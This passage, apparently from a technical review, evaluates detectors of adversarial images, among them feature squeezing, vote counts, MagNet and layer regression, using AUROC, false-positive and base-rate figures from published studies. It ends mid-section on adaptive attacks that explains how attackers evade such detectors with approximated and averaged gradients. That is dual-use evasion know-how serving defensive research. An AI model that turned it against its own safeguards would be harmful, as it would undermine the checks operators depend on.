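Conversely, two detectors with equal AUROCs can detect different shares of attacks at the same false positive rate. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a continuous score with an AUROC of 0.85 detects about 57% of attacks at a false positive rate of 10%, while the label match, with the same AUROC, detects 80%.

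On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.957 for feature squeezing, with a detection rate of 84.5% and a false positive rate of 4.9% at their chosen threshold. If they had kept only the yes-or-no answer at that threshold, the formula would give an AUROC of 0.898, even though the detector would make the same decisions.

*Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2025) lists the AUROCs of match-or-mismatch detectors beside those of continuous scores. Muschelli suggests a fairer comparison, between the binary test's detection and false positive rates and those of the continuous test at its best threshold. For adversarial example detectors, comparing detection rates at the same false positive rate probably makes more sense, since the operator usually has a limit on false alarms.

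### Why votes come in steps

Classifying several modified copies gives a finer score. With K copies, the K + 1 possible vote counts give K useful thresholds.

If each of six modified copies of a clean image has an independent 5% chance of changing its label, the chance that all six keep the label is 0.95⁶, or about 73.5%. Raising an alarm at the first change therefore gives a false positive rate of about 26.5%. The second column of the table gives the rates for stricter rules.

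| Label changes needed for an alarm | False positives, independent changes | False positives, changes concentrated in a tenth of images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 26.5% | 14.8% |
| 2 or more | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| 3 or more | 0.2% | 4.8% |

Suppose a detector classifies six modified copies of each image, and each copy of a clean image independently has a 5% chance of changing the label. Flagging images with at least one, two or three changes gives false positive rates of 26%, 3.3% and 0.2%. An operator who can tolerate 10% therefore has to require two changes, and one who can tolerate 1% has to require three. If each copy of an attacked image has a 60% chance of changing the label, moving from two changes to three lowers the detection rate from 96% to 82%.

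Random flagging can fill the gaps between thresholds. The operator could flag every image with three or more changes, plus a random quarter of those with exactly two. That gives a false positive rate of about 1% and a detection rate of about 86%, which lies on the straight line between the points for the two rules. The AUROC's half credit for ties is equivalent to the same kind of random choice, since *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) defines the measure with ties resolved at random. A random choice contains no information about the image, so it can't lift the curve above the line.

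Muschelli objects to drawing these diagonal lines at all for an inherently discrete score, because they suggest settings that the test does not have. In Muschelli's example, a four-level score with three useful thresholds has almost the same AUROC as a two-level score, about 0.60. A plot with steps instead of diagonals would distinguish the two scores.

The third column of the table shows what happens when the label changes are not independent. It assumes that a tenth of clean images lie near a class boundary and change label on 41% of copies, while the rest change on 1%, so the average is still 5%. Fewer images change label at all, but those that do tend to change repeatedly, and the rule of three changes produces about 21 times as many false alarms as the independent calculation predicts.

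Real classifiers resemble the third column more than the second. Kalita and Singh found that label changes on clean images occur mostly where the logit margin is small, so an image whose label changes under blur is also more likely to change label under noise. The copies also differ greatly in how often they change the prediction. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression changed 21.7% of predictions and a slight increase in contrast changed only 2.5%, so JPEG compression would trigger most alarms under a rule that flags any change. On their retinal scans, a two-degree rotation left every image unchanged, so the six copies gave at most six different vote counts instead of seven. An operator should therefore measure each rule's false positive rate on clean images rather than calculate it from the average.

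### Distances are continuous but bunched

Label matches and vote counts give only binary or stepwise scores, but feature squeezing, as Xu and colleagues published it, uses an L1 distance that varies continuously. Later descriptions sometimes obscure this. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples, Adversarial Attacks* (2025), for example, describes feature squeezing as comparing the model's decision on filtered copies with its decision on the original, which a reader could easily take to mean comparing labels. Feature squeezing would have the same limitation only if someone reimplemented it that way.

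There is a weaker version of the criticism that does apply. Xu and colleagues plotted the distances for three datasets and found that legitimate images peaked near 0 and adversarial ones near 2, with relatively few in between. The softmax function explains most of this. With only two classes, the L1 distance is twice the change in the probability of either class. Suppose the original image gives its predicted class a lead of 6 in the logits:

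| Lead of the same class on the modified copy | L1 distance |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 1.76 |
| −4 | 1.96 |

The lead falls by equal steps, but nearly all of the change in the distance occurs while the lead is between 2 and −2. If a classifier is confident about both versions of an image, the distance is close to 0 or close to 2, so it provides little information beyond whether the label changed.

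Scores within a bunch still differ, and those differences can be useful. Xu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0029 on MNIST, which is deep inside the lower bunch, and detected 98% of successful attacks at a false positive rate of 4%. Any threshold between 0.1 and 1 would have discarded most of the information in those differences.

Distances bunched near the maximum of 2 are less useful. When Xu and colleagues reduced CIFAR-10 photographs to one bit per colour channel, so many legitimate images changed class with near certainty that the threshold had to be 1.9997 to keep false positives within the 5% limit. Only 1.3% of successful attacks scored above that threshold, because attacked images could score almost no higher than those legitimate images.

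MagNet's softmax temperature reduces this bunching, although Wiyatno and colleagues describe its purpose as numerical stability.

The opposite problem occurs when a classifier has very low confidence. Kalita and Singh trained the final layer of one network for only 50 steps. It classified 79% of images correctly, but with an average confidence of 25.5%. If a network with that confidence has ten classes and spreads the remaining probability evenly, changing its predicted class gives an L1 distance of only about 0.34. A detector using the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14 would miss every such change.

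### Comparing only the top confidence

Some scores compare the highest probability before modification with the highest probability afterwards, whichever class each belongs to. Such a score can miss a change in the predicted class, which is the change the detector is meant to catch. In the earlier example of an attacked cat picture, the top confidence moved only from 0.95 for "dog" to 0.90 for "cat", although the L1 distance was 1.76. For the ordinary cat picture, the probability of "cat" fell from 0.95 to 0.80, so this score would be three times as high for the clean picture as for the attacked one.

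Top confidence is likely to change little when squeezing undoes a strong attack, even though the class changes, because the attack produces a confident mistake and a squeezer that works well restores a confident correct answer. Kalita and Singh point out this flaw in their own measure of confidence change, which they combine with the vote count. They tried replacing the measure with total-variation distance, which is half the L1 distance and responds to a change of class. The combined score for finding ordinary mistakes on clean images improved only from 0.819 to 0.828. The vote count had already registered most of the class changes, so the flaw matters more for a detector that uses top confidence alone.

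### When most alarms are false

However fine the score, a detector has to cope with how rare attacks are. If a share p of inputs is hostile, the share of alarms that are true is

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

The earlier example had one attack per 1,000 inputs, a detection rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, about one in 589 of the same detector's alarms is true (0.17%).

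This is easy to overlook in published tests, which often use equal numbers of clean and attacked images. On such a set, 94% of the same detector's alarms would be true. A precision-recall plot shows the share of alarms that are true at each detection rate, and *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* argues for using it when one class is rare. The plot helps only if the test set, or a correction to the figures, reflects how rare attacks are in practice.

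Xu and colleagues chose their threshold to limit false positives rather than to maximize accuracy, because they expected real traffic to be mostly benign. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses a less strict threshold for feature squeezing, which allows 20% false positives on the training data. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial, only about one alarm in 2,000 at that threshold would be a real attack, even if the detector caught every attack.

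A continuous score at least lets the operator accept more missed attacks in exchange for fewer false alarms, which a label match does not. When Xu and colleagues tightened their CIFAR-10 detector to a false positive rate of 1.28%, it still caught 61.9% of successful attacks. At one attack per 10,000 inputs, that would raise the share of alarms that are real attacks from 0.17% to about 0.48%.

For half the alarms to be true at a detection rate of 85%, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0085%, or one false alarm per 11,800 clean inputs. Verifying such a low rate takes a lot of data. If a detector flagged none of 550 legitimate images, about as many as Xu and colleagues used to set their CIFAR-10 threshold, its actual false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.5%, about 60 times the required rate.

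The operator can also look for attacks in groups of inputs. *USAD* (2026) tests whether a whole batch differs from clean data, and notes that a smaller share of attacked inputs requires a larger batch. The required batch size is inversely proportional to the square of that share. Suppose the detector flags 85% of attacked inputs and 5% of clean ones, and the operator wants the expected number of alarms to be three standard deviations above normal. If a tenth of the inputs are attacked, a batch of about 67 is enough. If one in 10,000 is attacked, the batch must contain about 67 million inputs, and the operator must know the normal alarm rate almost exactly.

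Grouping inputs by sender is more promising because an attacker may need many attempts, and grouping puts them together. Xu and colleagues flagged 20% to 25% of the adversarial examples that failed to fool the classifier, compared with 4% to 8% of legitimate images. The CIFAR-10 figure for failed attacks is based on very few images, since nearly all the attacks on that model succeeded. If these rates held, 50 failed attempts from one account would produce at least ten alarms on average, compared with two to four for 50 legitimate images from an ordinary user. The difference would be less clear for a user whose poor camera repeatedly causes false alarms.

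### More copies, averages and internal features

The most direct way to refine a vote count is to add copies, which gives a more precise estimate of how often a given image changes label. But if a clean image near a boundary and an attacked image both change label on 40% of copies, the count cannot separate them, however many copies are used. *USAD* similarly notes that larger batches cannot compensate for an absent signal. Copies also take time. Six copies require seven classifications per image, and Kalita and Singh measured slowdowns of 8 to 15 times when they included the time spent making the copies.

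A simpler refinement is to record which copies changed the label. Six copies can produce 64 patterns of changed and unchanged labels, whereas a count has only seven possible values. The detector could then give more weight to a label change under a slight contrast adjustment than to one under JPEG compression, because the former is rare on clean CIFAR-10 images. The operator would have to learn the weights from data, and they would be sound only if attacked images did not show the same pattern as clean ones.

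Averaging the probabilities over the copies gives a continuous score. Kalita and Singh did this with mirrored and slightly shifted views, and used the highest averaged probability to predict whether the classifier was right. On clean CIFAR-10 images, across 14 networks, the AUROC was 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the confidence on the original image alone. In a second group of 13 models, averaging and the original confidence both scored 0.865, while counting how many views agreed on the label scored 0.742. This suggests that counting labels discards much of the useful information in the copies. However, these results concern ordinary mistakes, and averaging is less suited to detecting attacks that only one squeezer exposes. In the earlier example with three squeezers, averaging the distances would give 0.95 instead of the maximum of 1.76, because the smaller distances lower the average.

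Comparing internal features goes further, because it bypasses the softmax function and doesn't depend on the label changing. Jonas and Evans, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Defenses Using Internal Layers*, kept the squeezer from feature squeezing and replaced the final L1 distance with an average over all n activation layers of the network:

score = (1/n) Σ d(g_l(x), g_l(x′))

Here x′ is the squeezed copy, g_l is the output of layer l, and d is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them. The idea is that an attack starts as a small change at the input and must grow somewhere inside the network before it can change the class, so the intermediate layers should show traces of it.

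They tested this on 10,000 FGSM examples from CIFAR-10, which feature squeezing detects poorly. With two-by-two median smoothing, the original distance detected 12% of them and the internal score detected 98%, both with fewer than 5% false positives. The improvement is large, but it comes from one attack on one network, with a budget of 0.1, or about 25 of 255 brightness levels. That is roughly six times the change in the FGSM examples that Xu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and changes this large may be unusually easy to detect in the early layers. Jonas and Evans had not yet tested the score against adaptive attackers.

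Kalita and Singh found the same ordering with much weaker PGD attacks. The AUROC was 0.76 for the vote count, 0.83 for the combined score and 0.91 for the shift in the features just before the final layer.

Some recent detectors compare features inside the classifier without making modified copies of the input. Mumcu and Yilmaz train a small network on clean images to predict the features near the end of the classifier from those in earlier layers, and use the size of the prediction error as the score. On an attacked image, the early features should look fairly normal while the late ones do not, so the error should be larger. The score is continuous and needs no second classification. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) also uses inconsistency between layers, partly because detectors that transform the input depend heavily on tuning a threshold. But a layer-based detector also needs a threshold,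 which its designers fit on clean images.

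## Tests against attackers who ignore the defence

The simplest way to test the fragility premise, which needs no detector, is to modify a set of attacked images and count how many return to the correct class. The fraction that do is called the destruction rate. Kurakin and colleagues measured it for images that had been printed and photographed, using four limits on the size of the adversarial perturbation.

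| Budget (brightness levels out of 255) | FGSM | BIM | BIM aimed at the least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |

Photographing the FGSM images stopped most of them from fooling the classifier at the smallest perturbation budget, but only an eighth of them at the largest. BIM images also survived being photographed more often as the budget grew, though the increase was smaller. Each set contains so few images that small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

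### What the modification does to clean images

Destruction rates don't measure damage to clean images, which causes false positives in a detector. Kurakin and colleagues also photographed sets in which the network had classified every clean image correctly and every attacked one wrongly, with high confidence. In the FGSM set at 16 levels, photography restored the correct class for 5.1% of the attacked images and made the network misclassify 18.2% of the clean ones. A detector that compared labels before and after photography would have had a false positive rate of at least 18%. Its detection rate might have been well above 5.1%, since detection requires only that the label change, but nothing in these figures suggests that it would have been useful.

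The size of the effect also depends on the camera's distance from the image. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) applied the same measure to photographs of printed images and found that changing the distance severely disrupted most attacks.

Digital squeezers are gentler, but the two-by-two median filter still cost Xu and colleagues 5.55 percentage points of accuracy on legitimate CIFAR-10 images. At least that share must have changed label, so a detector that used this filter and compared only labels would already have exceeded the 5% false positive rate they were aiming for. Milder settings cost less and recovered less:

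| CIFAR-10 squeezer | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on legitimate images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 94.8% |
| 4 bits per colour channel | 44.8% | 93.1% |
| Non-local means (11-3-4) | 53.0% | 91.2% |
| Median, two by two | 77.3% | 89.3% |

On ImageNet, the same median filter raised accuracy on attacked images from 2.8% to 68.1% and lowered it on legitimate images from 69.7% to 65.4%. Filtered accuracy was higher on the attacked images because Xu and colleagues attacked only photographs that the network already classified correctly, while the legitimate set also included photographs that it misclassified. A fairer comparison for the 68.1% is the share of correctly classified legitimate photographs that kept their label after filtering, which was at most 94%.

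### The original detection experiment

Xu and colleagues then tested the full detector, with its L1 distance and combined squeezers, against eleven attacks. They counted each targeted attack twice, once aimed at the next class in the list and once at the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. They ran each attack on the first 100 test images that the network classified correctly. They left out DeepFool on MNIST, where it produced unrecognisable digits, and JSMA on ImageNet, where their computer ran out of memory.

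| Dataset | Attacks | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 9 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

These were strong results in 2017 for a method that needs no training, although the ImageNet detector exceeded its 5% target by a wide margin. The detection rates are probably slightly too high, because the squeezers were chosen using results against the same attacks. The overestimate can't be large on CIFAR-10, where the median filter alone detected 83.6%.

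A bigger problem is that the overall rates average over attacks with very different results. The table gives the CIFAR-10 figures, using the next-class version of each targeted attack. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Largest pixel change | L2 change | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.016 | 0.863 | 20.8% |
| BIM | 0.008 | 0.368 | 55.0% |
| DeepFool | 0.028 | 0.235 | 77.4% |
| JSMA | 0.896 | 4.954 | 83.7% |
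| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 0.012 | 0.446 | 98.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 0.650 | 2.103 | 98.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0.034 | 0.288 | 100% |

FGSM is the oldest attack in the list and needs the least computation, but the detector caught only 20.8% of its successful examples on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it caught 43.4% of FGSM examples and 64.4% of BIM examples. The samples are small. The CIFAR-10 rate for FGSM matches 10 detections out of 48, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 34%, but chance can't explain the gap between 20.8% and 98%.

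Six of the eleven CIFAR-10 attacks were versions of Carlini-Wagner. If the test had included only FGSM and BIM, the same detector and threshold would have given an overall detection rate of about 36% on CIFAR-10 and 53% on ImageNet.

### Why the older attacks were harder to detect

Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM and BIM make larger changes than the more advanced attacks, while the squeezers suit small changes. This is plausible for FGSM, whose L2 change was three times that of the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack, but it doesn't explain the BIM results. On CIFAR-10, BIM changed the images less than the L-infinity Carlini-Wagner attack did, in both largest pixel change and L2, yet was much harder to detect.

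Another possible explanation is that some attacks can produce any wrong class. FGSM, BIM and DeepFool were the only untargeted attacks in the experiment, and they had the three lowest detection rates on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Among the photographs, BIM images were more fragile when aimed at the least likely class, which is consistent with this explanation. An untargeted attack can produce a wrong class close to the true one, which might take less delicate adjustment.

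A more direct test found that letting the attacker settle for any wrong class did not make adversarial images more resistant to median smoothing, at least for the Carlini-Wagner attacks. In a short companion note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) ran targeted and untargeted versions of these attacks on a different CIFAR-10 classifier. After smoothing, the classifier correctly labelled 67.2% of the targeted L2 images and 68.2% of the untargeted ones. The differences were equally small for the L-infinity and L0 versions.

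In their note, Xu and colleagues suggest that the Carlini-Wagner attacks are easy to undo because they change the image so little, the same property that made them so impressive. This explanation is incomplete, because the attacks in the main experiment changed images more than the minimum needed to fool the model, so that it would make confident mistakes, and squeezing still undid most of them.

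Detection also depends on the classifier. The one in the note was only 78.3% accurate on legitimate CIFAR-10 images, and its detector had an AUROC of 0.871. At the threshold with the best overall accuracy, the detector caught 95.3% of attacks but also flagged 20.3% of legitimate images. Xu and colleagues blamed the classifier, whose predictions on many legitimate images were already unstable.

### The comparison with MagNet

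Xu and colleagues also ran MagNet's detectors on their own classifiers and attacked images, and tightened feature squeezing's thresholds until its false positive rates matched MagNet's. This is a fairer comparison than most in this literature. On MNIST, with 0.40% false positives, MagNet detected 95.6% of successful attacks and feature squeezing 78.8%. On CIFAR-10, with 1.28% false positives, MagNet detected 50.5% and feature squeezing 61.9%.

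Neither method was better on both datasets. The headline detection rate of 98% also depends heavily on allowing a false positive rate of about 4%. On MNIST, when the false positive limit was ten times stricter, feature squeezing missed about one attack in five.

### The same gap with other modifications

The weak results on FGSM and BIM make it natural to try other modifications. Liu and colleagues did this on ImageNet, testing each one separately on an Inception V3 network. They used 120 test images from each of three attacks and 360 clean ones. FGSM and BIM could change each pixel value by up to about 25 levels out of 255, much more than in the experiments on feature squeezing. Some of their results are below.

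| Transformation | Carlini-Wagner detected | FGSM detected | BIM detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits per colour channel | 99% | 42% | 8% | 32% |
| Median smoothing | 99% | 77% | 53% | 12% |
| Minimum filter | 91% | 70% | 90% | 17% |
| Horizontal mirror | 99% | 80% | 41% | 12% |
| Rotation by −30 degrees | 90% | 83% | 78% | 25% |
| Shrinking to 80% and enlarging again | 100% | 73% | 22% | 11% |

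Nearly all the modifications in this table work against Carlini-Wagner, but BIM requires much stronger ones, such as a minimum filter, which replaces each pixel with the darkest value nearby. A detector using almost any of these modifications would therefore look excellent if it were tested only on Carlini-Wagner images.

The first row is the most troubling. Reducing the colour depth triggered an alarm on 8% of images attacked with BIM and 32% of clean ones, which is the opposite of what the fragility premise predicts.

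Combining the transformations improved detection. The network that Liu and colleagues trained on nine scores reached an AUROC of 0.97, while the best single transformation reached 0.90 and 6-bit colour reduction only 0.58. But they trained the network on examples from the same three attacks used to test it, so the result is little evidence of how well it would detect examples from other attacks.

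### When attacked images are more stable than clean ones

Mumcu and Yilmaz found this reversal on a much larger scale. They attacked six networks on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. Three of the networks (VGG19, ResNet50 and InceptionV3) are convolutional and build features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The others (ViT, DeiT and LeViT) use the transformer design, which can relate distant parts of an image directly.

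All seven attacks keep their changes to the image within a fixed L-infinity limit. BIM, PGD and APGD, a refinement of PGD, are designed to fool the network under attack. The other four, PIF, ANDA, VMI and VNI, are designed to produce images that also fool networks the attacker has never seen. Feature squeezing's AUROC, averaged over all models and attacks, was 0.50 on ImageNet, no better than guessing, and 0.35 on CIFAR-100.

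The results behind those averages vary greatly. The table gives the mean over the seven attacks for each network and includes a simple detector that compresses the image as a JPEG and checks whether the label changes.

| Network | Feature squeezing, ImageNet | Feature squeezing, CIFAR-100 | JPEG label match, ImageNet | JPEG label match, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
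| ResNet50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| ViT | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| DeiT | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| LeViT | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

Across individual attacks, feature squeezing scored from 0.82 to 0.93 on ViT with ImageNet, and from 0.01 to 0.11 on VGG19 with CIFAR-100. These detectors do not work well on all transformers, though the ImageNet results alone might suggest that they do. On CIFAR-100, they scored far below chance on ViT and DeiT but very well on LeViT.

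An AUROC of 0.01 means that in 99% of pairs of one clean and one attacked image, the clean image had the larger prediction distance. The distance still separated the two groups, but the attacked images were the more stable ones. This can happen even when the changes on clean images are small. For example, if squeezing typically moves the prediction by 0.02 on a clean image and by 0.0001 on an attacked one, the AUROC is close to 0 although nearly every label stays the same. At any threshold with an acceptable false positive rate, the detector would miss the attacks.

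A defender who reversed the rule and flagged unusually stable inputs would have to know in advance which kind of attack to expect. On VGG19 with CIFAR-100, the reversed rule would detect these seven attacks almost perfectly. On LeViT with the same dataset, it would do far worse than guessing. It would also miss Carlini-Wagner images wherever they are as fragile as in the earlier experiments.

### How far to trust these numbers

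Mumcu and Yilmaz tested only on clean images that the network classified correctly and on attacked images that it misclassified. Networks tend to have less stable predictions on images they get wrong, so leaving out misclassified clean images should have reduced false alarms. This makes the poor results for feature squeezing more convincing.

It also shows that VGG19 classified only 4,257 of the 10,000 ImageNet photographs correctly, while the other networks got between 7,410 and 8,457 right. VGG19 normally classifies a little over 70% of such photographs correctly, so the experimenters may have prepared its images in a way that didn't match what the network needed. That could easily have made its clean predictions unstable, but it can't explain the even lower scores on CIFAR-100, where VGG19 got 7,045 out of 10,000 right.

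The attacks were also stronger than those in the original experiment. Mumcu and Yilmaz used each attack's default settings, which for PGD means a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255, or 0.031. Xu and colleagues' BIM examples changed pixels by at most 0.008 on CIFAR-10 and 0.004 on ImageNet, a quarter and an eighth as much. When Mumcu and Yilmaz varied the PGD budget on ViT from 4 to 128 levels, the results of most older defences varied widely. EPS-AD, a diffusion-based detector that averages an image's behaviour over many perturbations, performed worst against the weakest attack.

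Results also varied with the type of attack. On ImageNet, feature squeezing averaged 0.60 against PGD and APGD but only about 0.40 against PIF and VMI, two of the attacks designed to transfer between networks. Such attacks are meant not to depend on the details of one network, which may also make them less sensitive to small changes in the image. But the default budgets may differ between attacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

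### Five defences turned into detectors

JPEG compression and four of the other defences in the study were proposed as ways to clean up an image so that the network would classify it correctly. Mumcu and Yilmaz turned them into detectors by raising an alarm whenever the clean-up changed the network's label.

The low scores also imply that some of the settings were harsh enough to change the labels of many clean images. For a label match, the AUROC falls below 0.5 only if clean images change label more often than attacked ones. JPEG compression scored 0.33 against PIF on VGG19 with ImageNet. Even if no attacked image changed label, at least 34% of the clean images must have, and VGG19 had classified all of those correctly. Random resizing and padding scored 0.31 on VGG19 with CIFAR-100, which implies at least 38%.

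Such a detector would be unusable in practice. By comparison, JPEG compression changed about a fifth of predictions in Kalita and Singh's CIFAR-10 tests. Mumcu and Yilmaz give no JPEG quality setting, so it is hard to tell whether the compression was unusually severe or the network unusually sensitive. Sensitivity probably contributed, because JPEG compression scored 0.87 against BIM on ViT, which means it changed the label on at most 26% of clean images there.

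Comparing scores on the same network can also separate the effect of the attack from that of the network. On VGG19 with ImageNet, JPEG compression scored 0.33 against PIF and 0.53 against APGD. Both comparisons used the same clean images, so the difference must come from the attacked ones. It means that the share of attacked images whose label changed under compression was about 40 percentage points higher for APGD than for PIF.

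On InceptionV3 with CIFAR-100, the JPEG label match averaged 0.84 and feature squeezing averaged 0.34 against the same seven attacks. The attacked images were fragile under JPEG compression but not under those squeezers. A defender who moves to another network probably has to pick new squeezers, and a bad score for one set is weak evidence about modification in general.

### Layer regression

The same tests included layer regression, Mumcu and Yilmaz's detector, which predicts late features from earlier ones. Its average AUROC was 0.99 on ImageNet and 0.97 on CIFAR-100, and its worst result was 0.85, against ANDA on ViT with CIFAR-100. It took 0.0004 seconds per image, whereas EPS-AD was about as accurate in a smaller test but took three seconds.

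The choice of layers strongly affects the detector's performance. In a trial on DeiT with CIFAR-100, predicting from the first attention layer gave an AUROC of 0.70 against PGD, predicting from a layer near the end gave 0.57, and a combination of three early layers gave 0.87. Mumcu and Yilmaz used the best combination from this trial in their main CIFAR-100 tests on DeiT, which included the same attack. This gave the detector a small advantage, similar to the one feature squeezing had in its original experiment, but the detector's lead is far too large to be explained by it.

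Unlike feature squeezing, layer regression gave about the same results on ViT at every PGD budget. A stronger attack changes the late features at least as much as a weak one, but it may also make the wrong prediction harder to undo. These consistent results are an advantage for a defender who doesn't know how large the attack will be.

### Other recent comparisons

Several other studies have found that reclassification-based detectors do well against some attacks and poorly against others. *A Few Large Shifts* includes CIFAR-10 results for the detector by Yu and colleagues that combines noise with a count of attack steps. Its AUROC was 0.91 against Carlini-Wagner and 0.85 against FGSM, but only 0.59 against PGD and 0.54 against AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. CIFAR-10 doesn't fully meet the conditions that Yu and colleagues set for using the detector. On ImageNet, by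 contrast, its AUROC was higher against PGD (0.86) than against Carlini-Wagner (0.81).

Logit-layer testing, one of the same study's two scores, modifies the image with transformations learned from clean data and measures how far the prediction moves. It counts a prediction as unstable only if it moves a lot for a given change in the network's internal features. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was at least 0.97 against all five attacks, including the PGD and AutoAttack examples that had defeated the older detector. Modification can therefore expose strong fixed-budget attacks, at least if the designer fits it carefully to the classifier.

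Results are worse for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on these models. Feature squeezing had an AUROC of 0.560 against it. At a false positive rate of 5%, feature squeezing detected 2.4% of the attacks, so it flagged clean inputs about twice as often as attacked ones. Against a simpler version of the attack, it detected 6.4%, while the best of the three detectors compared detected 80.1%.

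Some recent detectors look for disagreement without modifying the image. *KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) compares an image's internal features with a typical example of each class in two ways, one sensitive to many small differences and the other to a few large ones. It raises an alarm if the two comparisons point to different classes. On CIFAR-10 it caught 97% of attacks, and 96% of its alarms were correct. With a different model on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it caught 94% of attacks, but only 71% of its alarms were correct.

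Studies also don't always mean the same thing by "feature squeezing". The version in *Provable Adversarial Detection* uses a single two-by-two median filter instead of three squeezers. In the original experiment, this change would have lowered the detection rate only from 84.5% to 83.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 85.9% to 81.6% on ImageNet. The missing squeezers could matter much more against an attack that the median filter handles badly.

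### What static tests leave open

An attack program that only tries to fool the classifier does nothing to keep the predicted label stable when the input is modified. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, warn that a detector can look effective against fixed attacks but fail once the attacker includes the detector's score in the objective.

A detector can perform much worse when the attacker tries to evade it. In *A Few Large Shifts*, the combined detector had an AUROC above 0.99 against FGSM and AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. When the attacker also tried to lower the detector's score, the attack fooled the classifier and escaped detection on more than three quarters of the images, at a false positive rate of 5%. Its budget was 8 levels out of 255, smaller than FGSM's in the first test.

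Static tests usually use clean images from the same collection that was used to set the threshold, which can hide false alarms too. In *A Few Large Shifts*, a threshold set for 5% false positives produced 5.58% on a separate set of 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. The same threshold could flag too many images that had been changed severely but harmlessly. Resetting it on images with the same changes brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%, so an operator who installs a new camera may need to recalibrate the detector even if nobody is attacking it.

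## Tests against attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows that the defender will classify the input twice can prepare for it. The altered input must still fool the classifier within the perturbation budget, but its prediction must also stay stable when the defender modifies it. If s is the detector's score and τ is the threshold for an alarm, the attacker needs an input x′ that satisfies

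g(x′) ≠ g(x), Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε and s(x′) ≤ τ

For feature squeezing, s is the largest L1 distance between the prediction on x′ and the predictions on its squeezed copies. In the earlier example, squeezing turned an attacked picture from "dog" back into "cat", and the distance was 1.76. An adaptive attacker looks for a picture that stays "dog" after squeezing. If squeezing changed the probabilities of cat, dog and lorry only from (0.02, 0.95, 0.03) to (0.06, 0.90, 0.04), the distance would be 0.10, less than the 0.30 for the ordinary cat picture.

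An attacker can also exploit a lenient threshold. Suppose the attacker alters a picture so that the classifier only weakly favours "dog", with probabilities of (0.30, 0.60, 0.10), and squeezing changes them to (0.80, 0.12, 0.08). The label goes back to "cat", but the distance is only 1.00, which is below feature squeezing's CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14, so the detector misses the picture. A detector that compared labels would have caught it.

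Attack programs usually combine the two aims, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, into one number and improve it step by step. A weight sets how much the detector's score counts relative to the classifier's error, and whether the attack works can depend on this weight.

### Why rounding and randomness hinder the search

The attack programs follow the gradient, which a squeezer can reduce to zero. With 5-bit rounding, pixels of 0.600 and 0.601 both become 0.613. The gradient through the rounding step is therefore zero, and the program gets no information about which way to move the pixel, even though a slightly larger move would change the rounded value. Median smoothing is less of an obstacle because, when one pixel in the window supplies the output, a small change to that pixel changes the output by the same amount.

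When the defence modifies inputs at random, each draw gives the attacker a different gradient, and a change that works against one draw may fail against the next.

Two techniques from 2018 largely removed these obstacles. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) explains both. One, from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner), replaces a step such as rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, but keeps the real step when computing the prediction. If the step cleans up an image, the approximation can often treat the image as unchanged. At 5 bits this is nearly true, since rounding moves a pixel by at most 0.016. At 1 bit rounding can move a pixel by 0.5, so the approximation is much less accurate.

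For randomness, Athalye and other colleagues averaged the gradient over many draws. If r is the random choice and f_r the classifier that results from it, then

∇E_r[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇f_{r_i}(x)

where the sum runs over n independent draws. The average points towards changes that work against most draws.

Tramèr and colleagues used both techniques against ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, approximate gradients alone lowered the classifier's accuracy to 35%, and adding averaging over 40 random deletions lowered it to 15%. Approximate gradients work only if the approximation resembles the step it replaces, and averaging doesn't help if the attacker optimises the wrong objective.

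### The attack on feature squeezing

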